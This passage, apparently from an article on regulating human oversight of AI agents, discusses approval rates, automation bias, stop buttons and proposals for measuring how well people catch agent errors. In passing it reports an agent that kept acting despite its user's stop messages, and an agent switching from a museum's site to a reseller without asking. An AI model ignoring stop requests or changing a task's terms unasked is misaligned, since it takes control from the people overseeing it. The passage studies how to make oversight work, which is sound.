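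Anthropic's proposal and the general rule both concern whether a person can step in, but the article requires more than the opportunity to do so. A company whose staff approve 97% of requests would struggle to show from that figure alone that they notice abnormal behaviour. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between the law and the shortcuts they observed, because a developer who skims an unfamiliar program may not understand it well enough to resist automation bias.

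A stop button also has to work from wherever the user is. Yue's messages from her phone, for example, didn't stop her agent. When an action takes only a second, the user can't press even a working button in time unless the agent pauses first.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' own accounts of failures, concludes that seeing what an agent does isn't enough to supervise it well. It suggests grouping the agent's actions by goal and alerting users when the terms of the task change, so that they approve the change instead of each click. In the ticket example, the agent would ask when it switched from the museum's site to a reseller, not at every field of the form. Nobody has yet shown that people catch more errors this way.

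*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that evaluations should measure how often people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and effort this takes, and whether they recover from the damage. Having an approval button doesn't show any of this. A rule based on such measurements would apply equally to approval, monitoring and automated reviewers. A regulator would still have to decide how many missed errors are acceptable, particularly when one person supervises many agents at once.
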